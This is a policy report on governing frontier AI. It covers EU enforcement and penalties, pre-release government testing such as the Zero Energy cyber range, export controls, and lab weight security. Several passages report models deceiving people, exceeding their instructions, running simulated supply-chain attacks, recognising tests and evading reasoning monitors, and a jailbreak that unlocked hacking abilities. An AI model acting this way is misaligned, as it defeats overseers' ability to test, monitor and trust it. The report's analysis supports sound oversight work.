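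It is too early to conclude that the Commission is unwilling to punish anyone. Its enforcement of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, also started slowly. According to Lawfare, the Commission opened proceedings against X within months, but none of its early cases produced a fine in the first year. Platforms still took the law more seriously once they saw that the Commission was investigating. AI developers may react the same way, though a year of investigation is a long time when models improve this quickly.

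### Independence and readiness to sanction

The AI Office is part of the Commission, which also negotiates trade and promotes European AI. The Commission's leaders therefore have reasons unrelated to safety to spare a company. Soares reports that when the Commission announced an €890 million fine against Google under a competition law for digital markets, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and said it would pay "a very big price". The Centre for Future Generations' *Enforcement spotlight* (2025) had already described how trade negotiations and calls for deregulation were reshaping the EU's enforcement priorities.

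The Google case may also show the Commission's resolve, since it announced the fine despite American pressure. But this was a competition case, a field where the Commission has decades of experience and its own investigators know how to build a case. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, told Soares that the first three to six months of enforcement would probably "set the tone for years". SaferAI and others had written to the Commission before August, urging it to use its new powers actively.

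A regulator also needs experts who are independent of the industry. When the Commission chooses outside experts, the implementing regulation requires it to consider shared ownership, staff or funding, and any contracts with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months. This guards against the kind of regulatory capture that preceded the Fukushima accident. But many of the people who best understand frontier models have worked for the companies that build them, and Lawfare calls the pool of qualified independent evaluators thin. A strict conflict-of-interest rule could therefore make evaluations less expert, even though it makes them more trustworthy.

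### Penalties elsewhere

The maximum fines for breaking frontier AI rules differ enormously.

| Jurisdiction | Who enforces | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| EU | The Commission, through the AI Office | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California | The attorney general | $1 million per violation |
| New York, from January 2027 | The attorney general, with a new oversight office in the Department of Financial Services | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
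| South Korea | The science ministry | 30 million won, about $20,000, after a grace period of at least a year |
| China | The Cyberspace Administration and other ministries | None for ignoring the frontier safety frameworks; for other AI rules, fines under general laws and suspension of the service |
| Japan | No penalties for companies in the AI law | None |

Staffing is harder to compare. California's attorney general's office enforces SB 53 alongside the rest of the state's law, because the act did not create a specialist regulator. Lawyers can prove that a company failed to publish a document, but they would need technical help to show that its risk assessment was wrong. New York's new office could build that expertise, depending on whom it hires. China's regulators have long experience registering and assessing AI services, though mostly to control content.

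### When does a fine deter?

Suppose a developer with $50 billion in yearly revenue is tempted to skip a safety measure that would delay a new model by two months. The largest fine the EU could impose is 3 per cent of revenue, or $1.5 billion. If the company thinks it has a 10 per cent chance of paying that fine, the expected cost is $150 million.

Two months' revenue is about $8.3 billion. If the delay would cost the company 5 per cent of that, it would lose about $417 million by waiting, so breaking the rule is cheaper. The fine alone deters the company only if the chance of paying it, *p*, is large enough:

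*p* × $1.5 billion > $417 million, which means *p* > 28 per cent

The company's size doesn't affect this threshold as long as both the fine and the cost of delay grow in proportion to revenue. Deterrence depends on how likely the regulator is to notice the violation, prove it and punish it. If each of these steps succeeds two-thirds of the time, the overall chance of punishment is about 30 per cent, just enough to deter. If the regulator proves and punishes 90 per cent of the violations it notices but notices only a fifth of them, the chance falls to 18 per cent. Spending on more lawyers would then achieve much less than spending on finding violations.

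The real threshold is probably higher than 28 per cent, because the Commission has to keep fines proportionate and will rarely impose the maximum. A fine of half the maximum would raise the threshold to 56 per cent. Doubling revenue in a year would have the same effect, because the cap depends on the previous year's turnover. A company whose revenue has doubled to $50 billion faces a maximum fine of $750 million. If that company were fined half the maximum, the fine would cost less than the delay, even if it were certain.

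The American and Korean fines barely affect this calculation. California would have to prove more than 400 separate violations before skipping the measure cost more than waiting.

#### What the sum leaves out

A company has reasons to comply besides avoiding fines. If a fifth of its revenue came from Europe, an order taking all its models off the European market for two months would cost about $1.7 billion, more than the maximum fine. A scandal can drive away customers and employees, and victims or prosecutors can sue, as California's attorney general did in November. For a company facing only small fines, these may be the main reasons to comply. But the calculation may also understate the temptation to break the rules. A developer that believes the first company to release a model will keep most of the customers could value two months at far more than 5 per cent of its revenue for that period.

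The sum also leaves out the harm to everyone else. If skipping the measure created a one-in-a-thousand chance of a disaster costing $1 trillion, the expected harm would be $1 billion, more than twice what the company saves. A fine that applied only after the disaster would have to exceed $417 billion to change the company's decision, and no company of this size could pay it. Regulators therefore need to penalise the company for skipping the measure, before anything goes wrong, and to have the authority to stop it from going ahead.

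### Could a small team of experts be enough?

Staff numbers are arguably a poor guide to enforcement capacity, because only a few companies build frontier models and a regulator doesn't need thousands of inspectors. Ten people who understand how a model might conceal its abilities, and who can work directly with its weights, could find dangers that several hundred officials reading company documents would miss. Centre for Future Generations' *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent not familiar faces* calls talent the "number one bottleneck" for such an institution. Touzet concludes that the AI Office, with its limited staff, should concentrate on the few developers with the most capable models.

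A regulator should hire inspectors who understand models well, because an inspector who knows much less about them than the developer does may approve whatever the developer presents.

But even an expert regulator needs enough people. If the safety unit's 38 staff divided their time equally among ten developers, each developer would get the equivalent of fewer than four people to read its safety reports, follow new releases, investigate incidents and test models. In July, two major developers disclosed serious incidents within days of each other. The open letter of November points out that the most demanding duties in the EU depend on what developers declare about themselves, and asks for the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results. Verifying such claims takes time, even for excellent researchers.

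A team of this size could probably examine one or two models in depth, but probably could not also monitor the rest continuously. Outside experts can help with a planned evaluation more easily than with an emergency, because the Commission must first check their independence and security. Headcount is therefore a useful indicator mainly when it is very low. Above that level, a better indicator is whether the regulator has ever used its access to find a danger that a developer had missed or concealed.

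## What can government testing before release find and prevent?

A regulator's technical experts are most useful if they can examine a model before the public gets it. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) do this with developers' consent. AISI has found that some frontier models can take over a well-defended computer network without human help. There is much less evidence that either body has kept a dangerous model off the market.

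### How an evaluation works

A government evaluation has roughly six steps:

1. The developer lets the testers use the model, sometimes with its safeguards switched off.
2. The testers work within a limited time, which may be days or weeks.
3. They measure dangerous abilities. To test hacking, for example, they may use a cyber range, a simulated network that the model has to break into by planning many steps and recovering from failures.
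4. They test the safeguards by trying to trick the model into giving help that it should refuse.
5. They report the results to the developer and sometimes publish them.
6. The developer strengthens the safeguards, restricts the model to vetted users, delays or cancels the release, or does nothing.

Tests of a model's abilities show what it can do, and tests of its safeguards show how well they prevent misuse. A model that can hack a company may still be reasonably safe to offer to the public if it reliably refuses to do so. But thieves can strip the safeguards from a stolen model, so testers also need to know what it can do without them.

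Even strong safeguards can fail against a persistent user. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests when the company tested tricks for getting hacking help, up from 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. If every attempt had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of success, someone who tried ten times would have about a 59 per cent chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.915¹⁰). Real attempts are not independent, though, and OpenAI applies stricter limits to accounts it considers high-risk. Testers therefore need to examine how a company detects and blocks repeated attempts, as well as how often its model refuses.

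An evaluation only measures danger, whereas a release gate forbids a release until the developer meets a condition or an authority agrees. AISI is a research organisation inside a government department and has no power to block a release, so the developer decides what happens after a bad result.

Even when the results can't block a release, testing can lower the risk if it leads potential victims to improve their defences. When AISI published its latest results on hacking, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) responded with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). But defenders may not be able to respond fast enough. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that an NCSC official had warned in September that defenders could not yet use AI as freely as attackers.

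### The Zero Energy test

AISI published those results on 1 December 2026. It had asked three OpenAI models to attack Zero Energy, a simulation of the internal network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months building the simulation with the security firm SpecterOps, and the NCSC reviewed the design, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). In earlier simulations, AISI had deliberately left a weak route for models to find. Zero Energy had no planted route, so the models had to discover their own, according to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

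| Model | Successful runs | Median time to succeed | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Both Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do in its ranges before. No model had completed The Last Ones, an easier AISI range that simulates a small company network with weak defences, until Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview did so in April, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). AISI had expected Zero Energy to remain difficult for much longer.

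Twelve successes in a row are strong evidence of a high success rate on this network. If the true rate were below 78 per cent, the chance of 12 straight successes would be about 5 per cent or less (0.78¹² ≈ 0.05). By the same standard, a model that failed 12 times in a row might still succeed in as many as 22 per cent of attempts. At that rate, an attacker who made ten attempts would have about a 92 per cent chance of getting in at least once.

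The time limit also affects the result. If AISI had stopped every run after 24 hours, at least six of GPT-6 Astra's 11 successes would have counted as failures. AISI acknowledges that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, a larger budget or different prompts, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

Some features of the test also made the attack easier than a real one. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and nobody was monitoring the network for intruders. The range was smaller than most corporate networks, with no cloud systems or real users, although this also gave the models fewer ways in. AISI also misconfigured the range, so the models started with more access to internal systems than intended, though without any passwords. The results are therefore better evidence that the models can take over a network once they have a foothold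 than that they can break in from outside. AISI plans to test these two abilities separately in the next version.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, four days after AISI finished testing a pre-release version and two weeks before the results became public. The company told *The Guardian* that it had launched the model with tighter safeguards on riskier cybersecurity help and extra vetting for anyone who wanted broader access. OpenAI's safety assessment, the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), rated the model "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level in the company's safety framework. Approved security professionals can use a version that refuses fewer requests, but OpenAI still monitors their use.

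AISI's results support the "Critical" rating, and OpenAI added safeguards, as one would hope. But OpenAI had its own evidence for the rating, so it might have added the same safeguards without AISI's tests. Nobody has shown that the tests changed the release.

### Have government tests changed any releases?

#### The testers' record

CAISI began as the AI Safety Institute under President Biden, and the Trump administration renamed it. It has had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic since 2024, and it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026 (NIST, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*). The new agreements allow tests before and after release, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. Axios also notes that CAISI's previous director was reportedly pushed out after four days, which raises doubts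 about how independent its leaders can be.

According to published accounts, CAISI has completed more than 40 evaluations. This count is a poor measure of how much safer CAISI has made people, because an evaluation that finds nothing, or that a developer ignores, counts as much as one that prevents a disaster.

AISI has published results for models from several developers. Its tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 covered both abilities and safeguards (Digital Watch, *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*). AISI has also tested whether models take unauthorised actions. In 29.2 per cent of one set of simulations, GPT-6 Astra attacked the software supply chain by tampering with code that other programs rely on. It created fake identities and added malicious code to simulated open-source projects (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*).

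In *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI had described the same model as better than GPT-5.6 Sol at respecting security boundaries and staying within its authority. Both findings can be true, because a model can improve on its predecessor and still behave badly in many situations. This is a good argument for outside testing, since developers naturally compare a new model with their previous one, while the public needs to know whether the new model is safe enough.

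#### Findings that led to changes

Some government findings have led to better safeguards. In September 2025, OpenAI reported that CAISI had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate a computer for its user. An attacker who combined them with another weakness could have taken over the session about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day. CAISI found flaws that the developer had missed, but the product was already in use.

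The most dramatic case began in June 2026, when researchers at Amazon got Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one instance, to write code showing how to exploit one, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls*. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* gives a more alarming account, reporting that Amazon and five other companies found a way to unlock the full hacking abilities of Mythos 5, the more powerful model on which Fable 5 was based.

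On 12 June the Commerce Department imposed the export controls that led Anthropic to withdraw both models worldwide. Anthropic then trained a classifier (a program that detects and blocks forbidden requests) that stopped the technique more than 99 per cent of the time. CAISI reviewed the safeguards, and the government lifted the controls on 30 June. The new classifier also blocks harmless programming requests more often than before, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5*.

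Export controls did more to change Fable 5's safeguards than the government's own testing did. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers considered both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. If so, CAISI's opinion of the old safeguards would not have led anyone to withdraw the model. CAISI's review was still useful because it gave the government a technical basis for letting the model return.

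The government also asked OpenAI to offer GPT-5.6 only to vetted partners at first (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). It then worked closely with the company before the public release on 9 July. Testing may have delayed the release, but the government has not published a finding that would explain the request.

In September, OpenAI cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model failed the company's own safety and alignment tests, including tests of honesty, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*. The model deceived people more than its predecessors did and was more likely to exceed its instructions to finish a task. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, gives OpenAI credit but argues that a private company should not be the one to decide whether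 to release a potentially dangerous product.

The cancellation shows that testing can stop a release when the people who see the results have the authority and the will to act. It also supports Jackson's argument, because another company with the same results could have released the model. OpenAI had a replacement ready about seven weeks later, so holding the model back may have hurt the company less than a longer delay would have.

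### Executive Order 14409

In May 2026 the White House prepared an executive order that would have let developers give the government access to their most capable models for up to 90 days before release. Some officials had compared the idea to an "FDA for AI", after the agency that approves medicines. Trump called off the signing after the White House had invited AI executives to attend. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) describes an overnight lobbying campaign by Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, who reportedly dismissed the draft as "just something doomers wanted". Trump said he did not want a "blocker" to America's lead over China.

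He signed a nearly identical order on 2 June, with the 90 days cut to 30. The text, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, sets up a review in three parts:

- The government develops a classified test of models' hacking abilities, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
- A developer may ask whether its model is covered and may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
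- The developer and the government together choose which partners get early access, so that they can use the model to strengthen critical infrastructure.

Thirty days is a maximum, and a developer can decline to take part. The order rules out using the review to create a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The May draft had the same restriction, so even its longer review would not have been a condition of release.

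The government finished the detailed framework by its 1 August deadline but did not publish it. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* reports that it covers only closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, without clearly defining either. This excludes open models, even though their weights can't be kept from spreading after publication. The framework limits employees' access to a model during the review and requires secure storage and detailed access logs.

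#### The case for and against the order

The order's preamble says that the United States leads in AI because it refuses to overregulate developers, but that advanced models create new security problems. A voluntary review is an attempt to address those problems without slowing the industry. Giving trusted partners early access could plausibly help too, since they can fix weaknesses before attackers have the same model.

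Critics disagree about whether the order does too little or too much. Lennett quotes Senator Bernie Sanders saying that it "does almost nothing to protect Americans". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, fears that officials could use an open-ended order to control other aspects of AI, including content. The Next Web argues that the review works as a gate in practice, and that companies can't challenge it publicly because the tests and thresholds are secret.

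Thierer and The Next Web have a point that developers may feel pressure to accept a "voluntary" review. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department imposed its controls on Anthropic, which gives other developers reason to think that refusing could harm them. But this pressure is unreliable protection, because officials can apply it to one company and spare another, and no law requires them to act when a test shows that a model is dangerous.

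The secrecy is partly defensible. If the NSA published its tests, developers could train models to pass them, and attackers might learn which abilities the agency considers most useful. But Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026) contrasts the secret American threshold with the EU's public criteria. The framework is not classified, but an official told Axios that this did not mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone" (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*). Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision not to release it "baffling" (Forlini, 2026, *White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). The government could keep the test questions secret and still publish how many models it had reviewed and how many releases had changed.

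The order's narrow focus on hacking may be a bigger weakness. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would fall below a threshold based on cyber abilities. CAISI could still test such a model under its separate agreements, but only if the developer had signed one.

### What the tests can miss

#### Models that recognise a test

Models seem to be getting better at recognising tests. OpenAI reported in its system card that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing it was being tested than earlier models did. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that in some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Testers often read a model's reasoning to find out whether it has recognised a test, so this evasion could hide that recognition from them.

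A model's awareness that it is being tested affects some results much more than others. If a model breaks into Zero Energy's simulated network, it has the ability to do so, whether or not it knew the network was simulated. A model that fails may lack the ability or may be hiding it. Tests of behaviour are the most vulnerable, because a model that refuses to sabotage a simulated company may be refusing because it recognises the simulation. Regulators should therefore give more weight to results that show danger than to results that suggest safety.

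#### Versions that change after the test

Testers often examine a version of a model that its developer is still improving. In AISI's first tests, Claude Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in three of ten attempts. A later version succeeded in six of ten, according to Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. With so few attempts, chance could explain that difference. But the later version also solved a simulated industrial control system that no model had solved before, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

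The White House encouraged companies to submit models that were as close to release as possible, which makes the test more relevant. But a company that learns of a serious problem just before a planned launch has little time to fix it and strong commercial reasons not to delay. Testing an early version and then the final one would avoid this trade-off, though it would take more staff and access.

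People can also make a model more capable after its release by giving it new tools, more computing power or better instructions. A model that can't complete an attack alone might manage it with software that divides the work among several copies and checks their results. Even without such additions, success in one simulated network doesn't show the upper limit of a model's abilities, which is why AISI calls its Zero Energy results "a floor, not a ceiling". Governments need to repeat their tests as new tools appear and have some way to act on the results. If the model's weights are public by then, a bad result can only serve as a warning.

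#### Use inside the company

A test shortly before release comes too late to prevent accidents during development, such as the Hugging Face intrusion. Martin reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all reached real systems during security tests in the summer of 2026. Most of them got in by simple means, such as reusing exposed passwords or keys.

Government testers could cause the same kind of accident, especially because they sometimes switch off safeguards. AISI kept Zero Energy disconnected from the internet. Its configuration error did no harm outside the simulation, but it shows that careful experts can give a model more access than they intended.

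A government would have to examine a model before its developer let it run for long periods, write the company's code or attack practice targets in order to reduce the danger from internal use. OpenAI's system card has a chapter on how the company uses GPT-6.2 internally, which gives outsiders some information, but only at release. The American framework's limits on employee access also come late, because they apply during the review of a nearly finished model.

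### How China's system compares

China's mandatory security assessments for public AI services come closer to making release conditional on passing a test than anything in Britain or the United States, but they focus on content. A Chinese state think tank now tests for some dangerous abilities, but no binding rule makes a model's release depend on the results.

| Jurisdiction | Do officials test for dangerous abilities before release? | Can they block a release because of the results? |
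|---|---|---|
| Britain | Yes, if the developer agrees | No; AISI can only advise |
| United States | Yes, if the developer agrees | Not under the June order, though export controls had a similar effect on Fable 5 |
| EU | The Commission can require access, but lawyers dispute how far its powers reach before release | Yes, it can restrict or withdraw a model |
| China | A state think tank has suitable tests, but the mandatory assessment focuses on content | Yes for public services, but mainly on grounds of content |

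On paper, the EU comes closest to combining tests for dangerous abilities with the authority to act on the results. But it has less of a record than Britain, because the Commission's first known steps were requests for information, while Britain's AISI has published detailed results on several frontier models. Britain already has the tests but would need a law requiring someone to act on the results.

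## How does security at AI labs change the risk, and what can states do about it?

A government's power to test models and block their release doesn't extend to stolen copies. A thief with the weights can train the model to stop refusing dangerous requests and run it without the developer's filters or monitoring. Regulators can't make the thief shut it down, partly because they may not know where the copy is.

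Some safeguards are outside a model's weights. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a security blog, Anthropic's publicly available Fable 5 and invitation-only Mythos 5 have identical weights. Fable 5 is safer because separate classifiers block more requests. Someone who stole its weights would therefore get Mythos 5, with all its hacking abilities.

Using a stolen model is also far cheaper than building one. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) cites a reported cost of $78 million to train GPT-4 and an estimated cost of less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words) to run a model. At half a cent, $1,000 would pay for about 150 million words.

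Securing a model's weights can also reduce the risk of losing control of the model. The newsletter *Securing AI from exfiltration* lists both theft by a hostile state and a rogue system copying itself out of the lab as dangers. Some defences work against both, such as hardware that limits how much data can leave the machines holding the weights.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed about 30 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and defined five security levels (SLs) according to the attackers each should withstand.

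| Level | Attackers it should withstand | Examples of what it takes |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Basic access controls and staff training |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic, moderate efforts | Guarded data centres, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, terrorist groups and insiders | Few people with access to the weights, two independent layers of security |
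| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Security built into hardware, vetting of investors, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on an isolated network, eight independent layers |

In 2024 RAND thought SL5 was not yet achievable and would probably require help from national security agencies. The experts mostly agreed about SL1 and SL2, but not about the top levels. Some thought the measures for SL3 would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. The case for protecting weights against criminals is therefore fairly solid, but nobody knows how much safety the most expensive measures would add.

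Repeated attempts can turn a small chance of theft into a large one. If state hackers made ten independent attempts a year on a lab, each with a 5 per cent chance of success, the chance of at least one theft that year would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent. If better security cut the chance per attempt to 1 per cent, the yearly risk would fall to about 10 per cent.

There is little history to check such figures against. RAND counts at least one irreversible leak of a leading model, and arguably two, citing cases at Meta and Mistral. Neither leak led to a known catastrophe, but those models were much weaker than today's.

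### Where the leading developers stand

The newest assessment became public on 4 December 2026, when the *Financial Times* cited security reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic. Two people familiar with the matter put both companies at SL3 or just below (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, said this was "well below what you need" against a state like China.

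Anthropic reasonably objected that RAND had carried out the assessments without access to its internal systems, since outsiders can miss controls that a company keeps secret. But Anthropic's own August risk report supports a similar conclusion. Faisal notes that it described sophisticated insiders, and state attackers who use previously unknown software flaws, as "out of scope" for the company's current safeguards. The report added that no frontier developer met the necessary standard. According to the security blog's commentary, Anthropic's monitoring also did not yet cover all employees or all use of its sensitive computers. SL3 is supposed to protect against insiders, so these gaps make a rating slightly below it plausible.

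Researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian security firm, broke into OpenAI with Claude's help, according to CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model*. *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China* (Harjas, 2026) reports that they took control of two employee accounts in July. This is only indirect evidence about how secure the model weights are, since the weights should have much stronger protection than an employee's account.

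The break-in suggests that AI lets small groups attempt what once took a larger team. Because RAND defines its security levels by the attackers a lab can withstand, a lab has to keep improving its security to stay at the same level. A lab that met the 2024 requirements for SL3 and has changed nothing since may no longer be safe from criminals who use current models.

### What a state can do

Companies have a commercial reason to guard their model weights, but they will tend to spend less on security than the danger warrants, because people outside the company would bear most of the harm from a theft. Anne Neuberger, a former American deputy national security adviser, sees a mismatch between what labs say about the risks and what they spend on cybersecurity. Faisal reports that she thinks governments should require labs to do more.

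The most direct way for states to improve security at AI labs is to set a mandatory standard that specifies which attackers a lab must be able to withstand. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American proposal, would have federal agencies publish hazard levels for AI within six months, each with its own required safeguards, like the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle pathogens. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* is a first attempt to turn RAND's highest security level into requirements for AI data centres. But RAND warns that an overly prescriptive list of requirements can distract an organisation from its own weaknesses, so inspectors would need to check that the defences exist and test whether they work.

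*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* also proposes stationing independent examiners inside the labs, as the Pentagon does in its contractors' factories. Examiners with full access could settle disputes like the one over Anthropic's rating.

Governments can also help labs vet their staff. The experts RAND consulted generally agreed that insiders were a significant source of risk, and a state can check employees against intelligence that no company has. But vetting slows hiring, and a crude system could exclude talented researchers because of their nationality. Labs have started to recruit from intelligence agencies instead, and OpenAI has reportedly hired from the CIA (Constantin, 2026, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*). These recruits bring experience, but they lack a government's continuing access to secret information.

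A state can share some of that information. In September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the American cybersecurity agency CISA warned that Chinese companies were systematically extracting the abilities of American models. According to Townsend's *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026), the companies used distillation, which means collecting a model's answers and training another model on them. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that the agencies accused six companies of targeting Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. Distillation doesn't require access to the weights, so even SL5 security would not prevent it. Developers have to detect it from how customers use their models, and a warning that covers several companies can help them recognise a campaign that each sees only in part.

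Secure facilities are the most expensive kind of help a state can give AI labs. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national effort to reach Security Level 5 (SL5). The state could provide isolated buildings, trusted hardware and guards, which a company would struggle to arrange alone. Some of this would take years, so a government that waited until a model clearly needed SL5 would start too late.

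Finally, a government can refuse to buy AI from developers with weak security. This needs no new law in many countries, but it affects only companies that want the contracts. The Pentagon spent nearly $200 million in 2025 on bringing commercial AI into military and intelligence work, according to *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*. That may interest a large developer, but it probably isn't enough to make it rebuild its data centres.

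#### What four governments require or provide

| Jurisdiction | Binding duty to protect frontier weights | Other measures |
|---|---|---|
| EU | Yes: developers of the most advanced models must ensure "adequate" cybersecurity | The Commission can inspect and fine, and has asked developers how they prevent theft |
| United States | No general federal duty; California and New York make large developers publish and follow a framework that covers security | Public warnings about foreign campaigns; secure storage and access logs during voluntary federal reviews |
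| Britain | None specific to frontier models | Testing and security advice, both voluntary |
| China | None specific to frontier models, though general cybersecurity law applies | Voluntary guidance that mentions stolen weights |

The idea of protecting weights is uncontroversial. CSIS found security measures in every framework it compared except Anthropic's proposal, an omission it called surprising. But a later proposal by Anthropic (2026) would count any unauthorised removal of a covered model's weights as a critical safety incident, even if nobody had yet misused them.

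None of these governments requires a particular level on RAND's scale. An American developer can write a security policy for SL3, follow it, and still be exposed to foreign intelligence services. The EU's word "adequate" lets the Commission demand more, but the Commission has not yet publicly tested how much. Chinese officials seem to have other priorities. In September, Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, listed six major AI risks, starting with threats to political and ideological security (Martin, 2026, *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*).

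### Open-weight models

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download them. RAND points out that securing particular copies then has no value, and argues that developers should first consider whether a model's risks justify controlling access to it. Developers can make this choice separately for each model. Meta, for example, published the weights of Llama 2 in 2023 while promising to protect those of its unreleased frontier models, according to VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*.

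Defenders of open weights had strong evidence for their position at the time. VentureBeat cites a Stanford HAI brief that found little evidence of marginal risk, the danger an open model adds to what people can already do with closed models, search engines and textbooks. Open models have since become much more capable. Lawfare describes them as extremely useful for organising several kinds of cyberattack. It cites an evaluation in which the Chinese model Kimi 2.5 performed competitively on structured cybersecurity tasks about two months after the closed model Opus 4.5 was released, though it was worse at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. A later model from the same company, Kimi K3, was still much worse at hacking than the strongest closed models.

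These results also mean that lab security offers valuable but temporary protection. If an open model matches a closed one after six months, a criminal who steals the closed model gets its capabilities six months early. Preventing the theft gives defenders that time to repair their systems.

Events in 2026 have strengthened the case for openness too. In June, American export controls cut allied governments off from Anthropic's best models, which nobody could have done to a model running on those governments' own computers. British and American testers could examine the open model Kimi K3 without asking its developer for access, and such independent testing makes it harder for a company to hide a flaw. Open models also help defenders whose legitimate security work might be blocked by a closed model's filters. In July, supporters published an open letter on the importance of open-weight models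 (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*).

Scrutiny after publication may reveal that an open model is dangerous, but nobody can then withdraw it. A mistaken delay, which the developer can end by publishing, deprives the public of only some months of useful research and competition. A government therefore has good reason to demand more evidence of safety before a developer publishes a model than before the developer offers the same model through its own servers, at least if the model would give people a dangerous ability that no existing open model provides.

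For ordinary models, and for those that add little to what is already available, the arguments for openness seem stronger. The EU's duties for the most advanced models cover open-weight ones, so the Commission could in principle object before publication. The American review framework excludes open-weight models. Neither framework can stop a foreign developer from putting weights online.

### National advantage or safety?

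Governments often justify lab security with reasons that have little to do with catastrophe. *DeepSeek's boss made the case for export controls*, published in Transformer, reports that two senior American officials described distillation as "stealing" and seemed to care mainly about unfair competition. Critics can reasonably ask whether security rules would make people safer or just protect the lead of a few American companies.

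How much a lab's security affects the risk of catastrophe depends on what a thief could do with what they steal. A terrorist group that steals a model able to guide it through making a pathogen raises the risk of mass casualties, whereas a company that steals a method for making its chatbot cheaper to run gains customers without putting anyone in more danger. Theft by a rival developer may or may not add to the danger. A Chinese lab that already has an equally capable model gains little dangerous ability by stealing another, but if it copied a stronger model and published the result, it could spread dangerous abilities to everybody. Transformer makes this argument about distillation, since Chinese companies tend to release their weights and, in its view, have much worse safety practices.

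*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) notes that leaked research techniques can also erode a commercial lead and sometimes make dangerous abilities easier to obtain. Faisal reports that on 2 December the NSA warned that undisclosed discoveries by AI companies posed a "significant threat" to cryptographic systems. These discoveries may be an example of the second risk, because someone who stole one might be able to read sensitive data without stealing any model weights.

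Harjas argues that protecting a national lead is a safety measure. A developer that is well ahead has time to slow down and test its models, but theft would erase that lead when it was most needed. This is plausible only if the developer would use its lead that way. Several companies have dropped promises to pause unilaterally, so a state that wants safety from a protected lead would need rules on how companies use it. Better security could also encourage a lab to build more dangerous models, because it would worry less about their being stolen.

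### Secrecy and outside checks

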